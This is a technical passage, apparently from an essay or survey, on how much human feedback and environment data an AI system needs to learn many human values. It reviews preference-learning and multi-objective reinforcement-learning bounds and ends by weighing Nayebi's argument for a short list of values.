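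In an appendix, the paper suggests looking at how a person reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player named Alice calls a bet, either because she wants to win money or because she wants to flatter her opponent by losing. The two motives rank the outcomes of this hand in opposite ways. Her reasoning shows that she wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, and that she wants to flatter him if she judges his confidence and calls when she expects to lose. Reading this reasoning from a brain requires a further assumption about what the brain's internal signals mean.

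Under a simpler assumption, the user of the office assistant either gives the right answer 75% of the time or gives the wrong one 75% of the time, and the assistant considers both equally likely. The assistant then learns nothing about a request from one answer about it. Answers about all ten kinds of request still show which kinds the user treats alike, so the assistant can narrow the 1,024 privacy functions down to two that are exact opposites. It has then learned nine of the ten bits, and more answers of the same sort can't supply the last one.

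One question with a known answer is enough to identify the type of user. If everyone accepts that the assistant shouldn't publish the user's password, it can keep asking about this until one answer leads the other by five. This takes ten answers on average and identifies the type correctly more than 99% of the time, if mistakes are independent. The known answer is itself a normative assumption, and if it is wrong, the assistant will confidently get every kind of request backwards.

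The number of known answers the assistant needs depends on what the user's mistakes have in common. If the user errs in the same direction on every value, one known answer is enough for any number of values. If the direction can differ from one value to the next, the assistant needs one for each of the M values. If it can differ for every kind of request within each value, the assistant needs to know all the answers in advance, and the user's judgements add nothing.

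## Learning many reward functions that share structure

So far, the office assistant has learned the user's privacy value one kind of request at a time. A reward model usually has to score requests that no rater has judged, so it needs a rule that generalizes across requests. Theorists mostly analyse a linear rule, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an action, such as how much personal data a message contains and how much time it saves. Learning the value then means learning the d weights.

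### One reward with d features

Most theoretical work on RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks the better of two actions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in reward. This is the earlier formula for a judge's accuracy with the attention β set to 1.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed the case in which each of d items has its own quality score and no other features. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes the observed answers most probable. After n comparisons, its squared error is of order d/n, and no method improves on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the upper bound to arbitrary features. With probability at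 least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

With d features, reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons, ignoring the constant factor.

The constant can be large. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons includes the factor (2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ)², where x is the largest reward the model allows. This factor is about 26 for x = 1 and about 23,000 for x = 5. When one action is far better than the other, the person picks it almost every time, so the answers give little information about how much better it is.

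Shah and colleagues show that, under comparable noise, the error shrinks at the same rate for numerical ratings and comparisons as the number of judgements grows, with only the constants differing, even though a rating can carry more than one bit. Which format is better depends on how noisy people are when they use it.

These bounds limit error on comparisons like those in the data. If the two messages in every pair contained equal amounts of personal data, the raters' answers would provide no information about the privacy weight, and the error measure would not include mistakes in that weight. This omission matters once a system acts on the reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the raters make. An action that rarely appears in the data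 can get far too high a score by chance, and the policy then chooses it. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to score each policy by the lowest expected reward consistent with the data. If the data cover the features of good actions, the loss then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), the best possible rate.

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from the original model, which can reduce the number of samples needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports recent results in which the required number of samples is proportional to 1/ε with this penalty, instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, these factors are 100 and 10,000.

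### Choosing the questions

A learner may need far fewer answers if it can choose which comparisons to ask about. Suppose the office assistant knows that the user cares only about privacy and speed, with weights that add up to 1. Every comparison it happens to see trades one unit of privacy against one unit of speed, and the user always picks privacy. The assistant can predict every future answer of this kind, but the privacy weight could still be anything from 0.5 to 1.

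*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that this gap between predicting answers and recovering weights is general. With error-free answers, a passive learner can correctly predict a share 1 − ε of new comparisons after order d/ε examples, but for many distributions of comparisons it can't recover the weights from any reasonable number of examples. A learner that chooses its own pairs can recover them. In the example, the assistant could ask whether the user would give up one unit of privacy for three units of speed, which tests whether the privacy weight is above 0.75. It could then adjust the ratio after each answer to halve the range of possible weights. Six answers would locate the privacy weight to within 0.01.

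A user's mistakes can help a passive learner if they follow a known pattern. In the one-for-one trade, a perfectly consistent user's answers reveal only which weight is larger. But if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and favour privacy 60% of the time, the two weights differ by about 0.4. Since they sum to 1, the weight on privacy is about 0.7 and the other is about 0.3.

The same mistakes limit how many questions an active learner can avoid asking. If no feature exceeds 1, changing the privacy weight by 0.01 changes the probability of any answer by at most half a percentage point. Detecting a shift that small takes on the order of 10,000 answers, whichever questions the assistant picks. Active learning can reduce thousands of answers to six only if the user is reliable even when the two options are almost equally good.

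Adapting questions to earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to rank separate items, even when the answers are noisy. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) describes a case in which the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items if the learner adapts its questions, and with the cube if it doesn't. Without noise, adapting helps because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours in the ranking, and a learner that picks pairs in advance doesn't know which items are neighbours. It may have to compare nearly all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 items, whereas an ordinary sorting algorithm needs fewer than 9,000 comparisons. *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (2015) also reports substantial gains from adaptive questions under the Bradley–Terry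 model.

The best questions to ask depend on what the learner has to get right. Many methods ask about the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that this wastes labels if the goal is to predict which response people prefer. Suppose the estimated difference is between 1 and 3 for one pair and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already certain, so the learner should ask about the second pair. Zhao and Jun's method concentrates on such near-ties and needs fewer labels than earlier methods on real preference datasets.

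Near-ties also take the most labels to rank. A reward difference of 0.05 takes about 100 times as many labels to detect as a difference of 0.5, because the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. The extra labels are worthwhile if a reward model must rank all responses correctly, but they help little if it only has to avoid bad choices, since picking the worse of two nearly equal responses loses almost no reward.

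All these methods need an estimate of their own uncertainty, which is hard to get for a large neural network. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) use an approximate form of Bayes' rule to update the uncertainty estimate for a neural reward model after each answer. They report better sample efficiency than other Bayesian methods on standard simulated control tasks.

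### One hidden reward behind many tasks

A person's goals change from task to task, but some concerns stay the same. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this by splitting the reward in each task into two parts,

Yₜ = θ* + Rₜ.

The agent knows the task reward Rₜ, such as the benefit of parking a car successfully. It doesn't know θ*, which covers concerns such as courtesy to other drivers and is the same in every task. In each task the agent proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what they would have done.

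Observing one task is not enough to identify θ*, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ* by binary search. In the office, it could create a task with a known benefit of 0.5 for sending a medical record. If the user still declines, their dislike of sending it outweighs 0.5, and the next task can offer a larger benefit. One demonstration shows what the user would do in every state, so the agent can run this search for all states at once. If each entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every entry to within 0.01, however many states there are.

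The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states because each demonstration contains more information when there are more states. With d unknown entries, each demonstration provides the answers to d yes-or-no questions, so seven demonstrations provide up to 7d bits.

If the agent can't choose the tasks, it may have to learn one entry at a time. Amin and colleagues consider an adversary who always picks a task in which the agent can't tell from what it knows which of two actions is better. The agent is then wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range for one entry. Every algorithm therefore makes at least order d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

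Their algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. It maintains an ellipsoid containing all the reward functions that could still be correct, and acts on the reward function at the centre. Each demonstration rules out everything on one side of the centre, and the algorithm then fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 1,570 mistakes, while the lower-bound argument gives about 33.

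Neither number depends on how many tasks there are. Each task has its own reward function Yₜ, but the agent has only one unknown to learn, θ*, so its mistakes stop accumulating. The person has to work for longer, because they must check the agent's policy in every task until they know it has learned θ*. Each check takes one yes-or-no judgement, so the number of judgements grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even though the number of demonstrations doesn't.

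The demonstrations must also be optimal, which rules out the irrational planners of Armstrong and Mindermann. If the person shows only one sequence of actions instead of a whole policy, the bound on mistakes rises to order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because chance events affect any single sequence.

### Many rewards in a small space

M values usually differ by more than a known term. If each value has its own d weights, one for each feature, and the values share no structure, the learner has to estimate Md numbers. For 1,000 values and 100 features, that is 100,000 numbers.

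The learner needs far fewer numbers if every value is a mixture of a few basic rewards. Suppose there are r basic rewards, each with d weights, and each of the M values combines them in its own proportions. The learner then needs rd numbers for the basic rewards and rM for the proportions, or r(M + d) in total. With r = 5, this comes to 5,500. Mathematicians call this structure low-rank, because the M × d table of weights has rank at most r.

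If the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, as it does for a single reward, then reaching ε = 0.1 takes ten million comparisons without shared structure (10,000 per value) and 550,000 with it (550 per value). Proofs for low-rank models tend to add factors of r or logarithms, so these figures are only a guide.

With low-rank structure, the total still grows with M, but each additional value takes only r numbers to specify instead of d. This saves nothing unless M is larger than r, because any M values can serve as their own basic rewards. The following table compares low-rank structure with two other kinds of structure.

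| What the values share | Numbers to learn for M = 1,000, d = 100 | Cost of one more value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100,000 | 100 numbers |
| Five basic rewards, mixed in different proportions | 5,500 | 5 numbers |
| Five types, with every value belonging to one type | 500, and the type of each value | 2.3 bits |
| One hidden reward plus a known term | 100 | Nothing |

With five types, the office assistant only has to learn which type a new user belongs to. If the user's answers are right 75% of the time and carry at most 0.19 bit each, this takes roughly a dozen comparisons. So few are enough only if users actually fit the types. A user who falls between two types will get a reward function that is wrong in some respects, and further answers can't correct it.

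### One model for many groups

Developers often want a single model that works for everyone, a goal computer scientists study as multi-distribution learning. Each of M groups has its own distribution of cases, and the learner must find one model whose error in the worst-served group is within ε of the best any single model could achieve. Here d now stands for the complexity of the class of models, which for a linear rule is again the number of weights.

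Learning each group separately takes order Md/ε² samples. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, showed that groups which agree on the right answers can do much better by pooling their data. A single model for all of them then needs only about log² M times as many samples as a model for one group, if M is at most of order d. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, dropped the assumption that the groups agree. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, then brought the total down to order

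(d + M)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, for every class of a given complexity. For the numbers used above and ε = 0.1, the total falls from ten million samples to 110,000.

The sum d + M reflects two tasks. Fitting the model takes order d/ε² samples, which the groups can share. Checking how well the model performs for a group takes order 1/ε² samples from that group. The algorithms alternate between the two tasks, drawing more samples from the groups for which the current model performs badly. This requires the learner to choose which group the next sample comes from, which a developer can't do with a fixed dataset that contains few ratings from some group.

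The low data requirement also depends on comparing the result with the best single model, which may perform badly. Suppose half the groups want the assistant to send medical records to relatives and the other half don't. A model that always sends them is wrong every time for half the groups. The lowest worst-group error any single model can achieve is 50%, so the theorem only guarantees an error close to that, which a learner could match without any data by tossing a coin.

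Giving the model each person's identity as an additional input would let it treat the groups differently. But learning the values of people who disagree takes little data only if their disagreements have some structure. If the groups have nothing in common, the model class has M separate sets of d weights, so its complexity is Md and learning the groups together no longer reduces the data needed.

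### Raters who disagree

Standard RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward function to them. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng et al., 2024) shows that this can fail when people's preferences conflict. It instead learns a separate reward function for each person, using a shared representation, and then combines them with a social welfare function. Maximizing the sum of the rewards favours the majority, while the leximin rule puts the worst-off person first. Collecting more comparisons doesn't settle which welfare function to use. The paper's bounds on the number of samples needed are larger than those for a single person.

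Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove sample bounds for both a shared representation and a small number of clusters. They describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single reward for everyone uses all the data but misrepresents people who differ from the average. A separate reward for each person avoids this but is imprecise, because it is estimated from few comparisons. Clusters lie between the two, and with more data for each person, a developer can use more clusters without losing too much precision.

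How the comparisons are spread over people also matters. Suppose 1,000 people each answer one question about sending medical records, and the answers split evenly. Everyone might be undecided, or there might be two opposite camps whose members each give their camp's answer 90% of the time. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, even with a million people. If each person answers twice, independently, the two answers match 82% of the time if there are two camps and 50% of the time if everyone is undecided. Learning what people have in common therefore requires several answers from the same person, and datasets that don't record who gave each answer lack this information.

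*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a reward model that adapts to its user. The bound depends on the number of raters as well as the number of comparisons, since a thousand answers from one person reveal little about how others differ. In the paper's architecture, a neural network learns reward features from many raters, and each person has a vector of weights on those features. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights must be learned. In experiments with language models, the adaptive model's advantage over a single reward for everyone grew with the number of raters and with how much they disagreed.

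In a similar method, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) express each user's reward as a mixture of basic rewards and estimate the proportions from the user's answers to about ten comparisons (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). In their human evaluation, people preferred the personalized output to the default output of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. Ten comparisons carry at most ten bits, so nearly all the system's information about these users must have come from the basic rewards, which it had learned from other people. The method improved responses for the people tested, but this doesn't show that ten answers identify a person's values accurately, since 50% would mean no improvement and users can prefer a response for many reasons.

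Developers can also choose which annotators to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical literature, describes methods that select a comparison and an annotator together, because some annotators know more about the question. This is sensible when there is a right answer, but when people disagree about values, a rule that favours the most predictable annotators could give less weight to those whose preferences the model hasn't yet learned.

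### Several objectives behind one answer

A single person may also have several objectives that conflict, such as speed and safety in driving. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people give one of four answers when comparing two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each option is better in some respect, which shows that the objectives conflict. Ordinary preference learning usually discards such answers.

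Their model extends Bradley–Terry to M objectives, each a weighted sum of d features. A clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of the differences on all objectives grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences spread out. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned probabilities of the four answers are from the true ones. After n comparisons, it is at most of order

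R Λ M^(3/2) d √( log(1/δ) / n ),

up to logarithmic factors, where R limits the size of the parameters and Λ the size of the feature differences. With R fixed, doubling the number of objectives multiplies the bound by 2.8, and keeping the bound the same then takes eight times as many comparisons.

With many objectives, the bound grows even faster because R must increase with M. The model behaves sensibly only if the parameter that controls "incomparable" answers exceeds about M/4, and R must be at least as large as that parameter. But this is an upper bound, and the model has only about Md unknown numbers, so the true requirement may be much lower.

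The bound also assumes that the learner finds the parameters that best fit the data. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so a standard training method may only find a local optimum. Their guarantee for a local optimum includes an extra error that depends on how often people answer "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data.

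A more serious limit is that a learner can predict the answers without knowing what each objective is. With three or more objectives, even unlimited comparisons don't identify them, because the probabilities of the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between the options and the spread of those differences. Suppose one option differs from another by 3 on privacy, 0 on helpfulness and 0 on honesty. Differences of −1, 2 and 2 have the same sum and spread, so the four answers have exactly the same probabilities, even though the option is better on privacy in the first case and worse in the second. With two objectives, the learner can tell them apart except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. The sum of the objectives is identifiable for any number of objectives, so a system that only has to maximize the total can still learn to do so.

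Asking about one objective at a time, such as which option is better for privacy alone, avoids the ambiguity. It also splits the problem into M ordinary single-objective problems, which together require on the order of Md/ε² comparisons if the objectives share no structure.

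## Many known objectives in one unknown environment

Suppose the office assistant has finished learning from people and can score any outcome on all M values. It still doesn't know the environment's dynamics, such as how often relatives who receive a medical record pass it on. That fact is relevant to privacy, helpfulness and many other values, whereas each value in Nayebi's worst case depended on facts relevant to it alone. When all the values depend on the same unknown environment, the number of samples an agent needs can grow much more slowly than M.

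### One dataset for every weighting

Theorists usually model such an environment as a Markov decision process with S states and A actions, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each human value is a reward function that gives every pair of state and action a score between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is the highest total discounted score an agent can collect and indicates how many steps ahead matter. If γ is 0.9, H is 10.

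In the preprint *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) considers a learner that knows all M reward functions but none of the transition probabilities. The learner can query a simulator with any state and action to get a random next state, and each query counts as one sample. After sampling ends, a user chooses nonnegative weights that sum to 1 for the M rewards. The learner must then find a policy whose total weighted score is within ε of the best possible from every starting state. With probability at least 3/4, a single dataset must work for all weightings at once, so the user may inspect the data before choosing.

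One of Wang's examples shows that having a good policy for each value separately is not enough. In an office version of the example, sending a record immediately might score 1 on speed and 0 on privacy, refusing might score 0 on speed and 1 on privacy, and sending a redacted copy might score 0.6 on both. An assistant that has prepared only for each value separately would never send the redacted copy, even though it is the best choice for a user who weights speed and privacy equally.

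### Logarithmic growth

Wang proves that the number of samples needed in the worst case is of order

(SAH³/ε²) · min{S, log(eM)},

up to factors that are logarithmic in S, A, H and 1/ε. The logarithm is natural, and e ≈ 2.718 is its base, so the last factor is 1 for a single objective. The rest of the formula is the known cost of learning to act well on one reward function.

For ten objectives, log(eM) is 3.3, and for a million it is 14.8. If S is at least 15, going from ten objectives to a million multiplies the formula by about 4.5, whereas a formula proportional to M would grow 100,000-fold. The number of states matters far more. Adding two yes-or-no facts to the description of each state quadruples the number of states, which increases the formula nearly as much as going from ten objectives to a million.

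Earlier work had suggested that much more data was needed. Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, found a bound that grows almost linearly, as M log M, and took this to suggest that learning the objectives together is essentially as hard as learning them separately. But this was only an upper bound for one algorithm, and it was for limiting errors in the estimated scores of actions, a somewhat different target from the quality of the resulting policies.

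### Why similar weightings can share data

The learner in Wang's upper bound samples every action in every state equally often, then uses the observed frequencies as its estimates of the transition probabilities. When a user chooses a weighting, the learner computes the best policy for that weighting in the estimated environment. The M rewards affect how many samples the learner needs to be confident about every weighting, but not which states and actions it samples.

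An obvious way to prove such a guarantee is to make a fine grid of weightings and show that the data are good enough for each point on it. The chance that a dataset is misleading about any one point shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, so the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A grid with ten settings for each of the M weights has up to 10ᴹ points, and the logarithm of that is proportional to M, so this argument gives a number of samples that grows linearly with M.

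Wang instead lists combined rewards, each the plain average of k of the M rewards, with repeats allowed. If the k rewards are drawn at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and k is at least log(4SA)/(2η²), then with probability at least 1/2 their average is within η of the weighted reward for every state and action at once. At least one average on the list must therefore be that close. With 100 states, ten actions and η = 0.1, k is 415, even if the user has put weight on a million objectives. The list then has at most M⁴¹⁵ averages, and the logarithm of that number is 415 log M. Many different weightings produce nearly the same combined reward, and the list doesn't count them separately.

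Precision remains a problem because an error of η in the reward can change the total score by Hη, so η has to be of order ε/H. Since k grows with 1/η², checking the whole list at that precision in one step would multiply the number of samples by about H²/ε², which is 10,000 for H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

To avoid it, Wang starts with coarse approximations and refines them in steps, halving η each time. Each halving makes the logarithm of the list's length about four times as large. But it also halves the size of the correction from one approximation to the next, which reduces the correction's variance, and therefore the number of samples needed to estimate it equally well, to about a quarter. The two effects cancel, so each of the 11 steps in this example needs roughly the same amount of data. Most of the proof deals with the complication that the best policy for a weighting may not be the best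 for any of its approximations, which rules out the usual way of calculating the variance.

### One reward for every subset of outcomes

Wang's lower bound uses an environment in which serving many objectives requires learning a whole probability distribution. Suppose the assistant can send a file through either of two channels. In both, the file stays in transit at each step with probability 1 − 1/H, then ends up in one of d places. With the first channel, all the places are equally likely. With the second, half of them are slightly more likely and the other half slightly less, but the assistant doesn't know which places are in which half.

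Each subset of the places has one value, which gives a score of 1 if the file ends up in that subset. To serve one of these values, the assistant only has to know whether the second channel makes that subset more likely, but to serve all 2ᵈ of them, it has to know which places the channel makes more likely. Wang restricts the possible patterns to ones that differ in at least a quarter of the places, so that for any two patterns some subset reveals a difference larger than the tolerance.

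If the second channel changes the probability of each place by a relative amount α, each arrival provides information of order α². Identifying the pattern takes information of order d, so by Fano's inequality the learner needs on the order of d/α² arrivals. Only one sample in H is an arrival, so this takes on the order of Hd/α² samples. The choice of channel changes the total score by an amount of order Hα, so the difference is just large enough to matter when α is of order ε/H. Substituting this value gives on the order of dH³/ε² samples for one unknown channel.

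The full construction has an unknown distribution of this kind for about half of all state–action pairs, which produces the factor SA. On the order of log A additional rewards let a weighting single out one pair of actions to test. Almost all the objectives are subset rewards, so d is about log₂ M, and doubling the number of objectives adds one more place to learn about.

With 20 places there are about a million subsets, but the proof requires d to be at least 128, and hence more than 10³⁸ objectives. For fewer objectives, Wang's theorem relies on the lower bound for a single objective, with a constant small enough to cover the difference. So the theorem shows that the information needed grows at most logarithmically between ten and a million objectives, but it doesn't prove that it has to grow at all.

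### Why the growth stops at S

The transition probabilities are the only thing the learner doesn't know, however many objectives there are. They form a table with one distribution over the S possible next states for each state and action. Once the learner has estimated this table well enough to plan for every possible reward function, adding objectives requires no more data.

Wang's second upper bound gives how much data is needed to reach that point. The learner has to estimate, for each state and action, the average future score after the next step. The future scores form a list of S numbers, one for each possible next state, so the logarithm of the number of lists in a grid covering all possibilities is proportional to S. The bound therefore has a factor of S in place of log(eM), and it holds for every reward function with scores between 0 and 1. The lower-bound construction has the same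 limit because its d places are states, so d can't exceed S.

Because of the constants in the proofs, the limit can matter even with few objectives, although log(eM) doesn't reach S until there are about 1.2 million objectives with 15 states, or about 10⁴³ with 100 states. With 100 states, ten actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee that covers every possible reward function requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ samples, while the one that depends on M requires 1.6 × 10¹⁸ for just ten objectives. If the other settings stay the same, the second guarantee requires fewer samples only when there are more than roughly 115,000 states. Wang's lower bound for a single objective is about 8,000 samples in the same example, so the theorem determines the rate of growth but is of very little use for estimating how much data a real system would need.

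### Exploring without a simulator

An agent in a real environment can't choose its starting state, so it has to reach other states by acting, and some may be very hard to reach. Researchers therefore also count episodes. In each episode, the agent starts afresh and takes a fixed number of steps, usually written H.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores before it knows any reward. The motivation is that designers often adjust a reward function by trial and error, and collecting new data after each adjustment is wasteful. For every state and time step, the algorithm learns policies that reach that state at that step as often as possible. It then gathers data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and following it. It can ignore states that no policy reaches often, because they hardly affect any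 policy's total reward.

After on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less for small ε, the agent can plan for any number of reward functions without collecting more data. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order S²AH²/ε². This is S times the number of episodes needed to learn to optimize a single reward function known in advance, and the extra factor of S comes from having to prepare for every possible reward function.

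An agent that knows the possible rewards beforehand can need far fewer episodes. In another preprint, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) give the agent a list of M reward functions and ask it for a good policy for each. Learning the policies separately would multiply the number of episodes by M, but their algorithm needs only on the order of SAH³ log M/ε² episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. It uses one model of the environment for all the reward functions and calculates an optimistic and a cautious estimate of the score for each. A wide gap between the two estimates indicates that the agent still lacks relevant data, so the algorithm explores more often with policies for the rewards that have the widest gaps.

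Their guarantee covers the M listed rewards but not weighted combinations of them. One could add Wang's averages to the list, but at full precision this would again multiply the number of episodes by about H²/ε².

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) study a problem between these two settings in *Accommodating Picky Customers*. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose future passengers will weigh comfort and speed differently, perhaps in ways that nobody predicted. The car's developers know the objectives but not the weights. The upper bound on the number of episodes is proportional to min{M, S}, so it grows linearly with the number of objectives, M, until M reaches the number of states, S.

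The table shows the factor by which each of these bounds multiplies the data needed for a single objective in an environment with 100 states. It leaves out constants, other logarithms and differences in H. Wang's bound is in simulator queries and the others are in episodes, so only their growth with M is comparable.

| Bound | What the data must serve | M = 10 | M = 1,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
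| Learning each reward separately | M listed rewards | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Jin and colleagues | Every possible reward | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wu and colleagues | Every weighting of M rewards | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Chen and Zhang | M listed rewards | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Wang | Every weighting of M rewards | 3.3 | 7.9 | 14.8 |

### A flaw in an earlier lower bound

Wu and colleagues also claimed a lower bound proportional to min{M, S}, which would mean that linear growth is unavoidable when the weights come later. Wang points out that a lemma in their proof is false as stated.

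The lemma concerns an environment with M outcomes and one reward for each. Every action leads to each outcome with a probability within ε/M of 1/M. The lemma is taken from a result by Jin and colleagues, who allowed any reward function. In their setting, a reward function could give a score of 1 to half of the outcomes, so the small differences in probability could add up and make the expected scores of two actions differ by order ε.

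In the version by Wu and colleagues, the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i under two actions, the difference in their weighted scores is

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 2ε/M.

The lemma only requires policies to be within ε/12 of the best. With 24 or more objectives, every action meets this requirement, so a learner with no data would succeed. The paper's upper bound is unaffected because it does not depend on the lemma.

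The same calculation explains why Wang needs 2ᵈ rewards for d outcomes. When the weights have a fixed total, no weighting of d single-outcome rewards can give a full score to a large subset, so Wang needs a separate reward for each subset. If every weight could be as large as 1, M single-outcome rewards could form all 2ᴹ subsets, and the argument for linear growth would work again at this step. The slow growth therefore depends partly on the convention that the weights sum to 1.

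This convention also affects how well a guarantee protects any one value. If a user gives a million values equal weight, a policy can fail completely on one of them and lose only a millionth of the maximum score. A user who finds that failure unacceptable has to give the value a much larger weight or impose a strict limit, which a weighted sum can't express.

### The cost of learning the rewards

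Wang's theorem does not count the data needed to learn the rewards from people. The learner receives a complete table for each objective, with a score for every state and action. For a million objectives, 100 states and ten actions, the tables contain a billion scores, none of which count as samples.

If the scores have to come from human judgements, collecting those judgements can easily require more data than learning the environment. When values share no structure, the number of comparisons needed to learn them grows in proportion to the number of values, M. Going from 1,000 values to a million multiplies the number of comparisons by 1,000, while the factor for learning the environment rises from 7.9 to 14.8.

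Mistakes in the learned rewards also carry over into the policy. If every score is within η of the correct one, the policy that looks best can lose up to 2Hη in total. With H = 10, keeping this loss below 0.1 requires scores accurate to 0.005 for every state and action, including those no rater has judged. More samples from the simulator can't correct these errors, because they show only what happens next.

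The theorem also doesn't count the bits needed to communicate the weights, but this number is small even for a million objectives. A user could describe a weighting approximately by naming 415 rewards whose simple average comes within 0.1 of the weighted average. Each name takes about 20 bits, so the whole description takes about 8,300 bits.

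## Whether the bounds call for a short list of values

Nayebi argues that aligning AI systems with "all human values" is intractable because, by his lower bound, even agents with unlimited computing power must communicate more for every additional value. People should agree on a few values instead, he says. He calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle.

Because Proposition 1 covers every protocol, a better way of collecting feedback can't reduce the information needed for the proposition's hard instances below order M. Any further reduction has to come from a smaller M.

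Nayebi's lecture *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives two ways to choose a short list of values. One is to choose values for each setting. A coding agent, for example, has to write working, well-documented code but doesn't have to settle moral questions. The other is to pick a "neutrally universal" target, such as keeping humans in control, which people can accept without agreeing on ethics. Nayebi adds that ethics varies too much with context and culture for people to reach consensus on a complete list. This argument for a short list is separate from the bounds, because people may go on disagreeing about ethics however many bits they exchange.

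### Whether linear growth is a barrier

Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any polynomial. Communication proportional to M, the number of values, grows far more slowly, and even reading out a list of M values takes time proportional to M. On Nayebi's hard instances, a million values require each agent to send about half a megabyte. He writes that an "exponentially large or high-entropy set of human values" forces exponential communication, but this holds only if the values are independent.

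Linear growth can still be a serious obstacle when the information has to come from human judgements. Learning a million values from a judge who is right 75% of the time would take 26 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, these would take one user about 36 years of full-time work, although 1,000 raters who shared the same values could finish in about two weeks.

Shortening the list of values doesn't necessarily reduce the information needed. "Do what the user would want" is one value, but it may depend on everything the user cares about and so require as much information as a full list.

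### Whether human values are many and independent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that human values have no short description, because evolution gave people many desires that don't derive from a single principle. He also thinks leaving out one value could ruin the result. For example, a future that satisfied every human value except the dislike of boredom might consist of one pleasant experience repeated forever.

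If Yudkowsky is right, M may be large, as Nayebi's argument requires, but a short list of values would then be a poor description of what people want. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't establish how many bits human values contain, or how many of those bits an AI system would still lack after learning about people in general. Complex values can still be largely predictable from one another, or from what other people value.

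One reply to Yudkowsky starts from the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Whatever people value innately has to fit into that, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. But people also acquire values from experience and culture, which the genome doesn't contain. The genome also works only inside a developing body, so an AI system without one might need a longer description of the same values. The limit is also loose, since six billion bits would be enough for about 1.5 billion independent values at 4.1 bits each.

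A similar limit applies to learned values, because the brain has to store them. It has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so even a generous estimate of ten bits per synapse gives a capacity of about 10¹⁵ bits. In Nayebi's example with a separate objective for every state of the world, the objectives would exceed this capacity once each state had 48 yes-or-no facts. Real situations differ in far more than 48 ways, and people still manage to judge new ones, so they must be applying rules that cover many situations. One person therefore can't hold exponentially many independent values, but could still hold a very large number.

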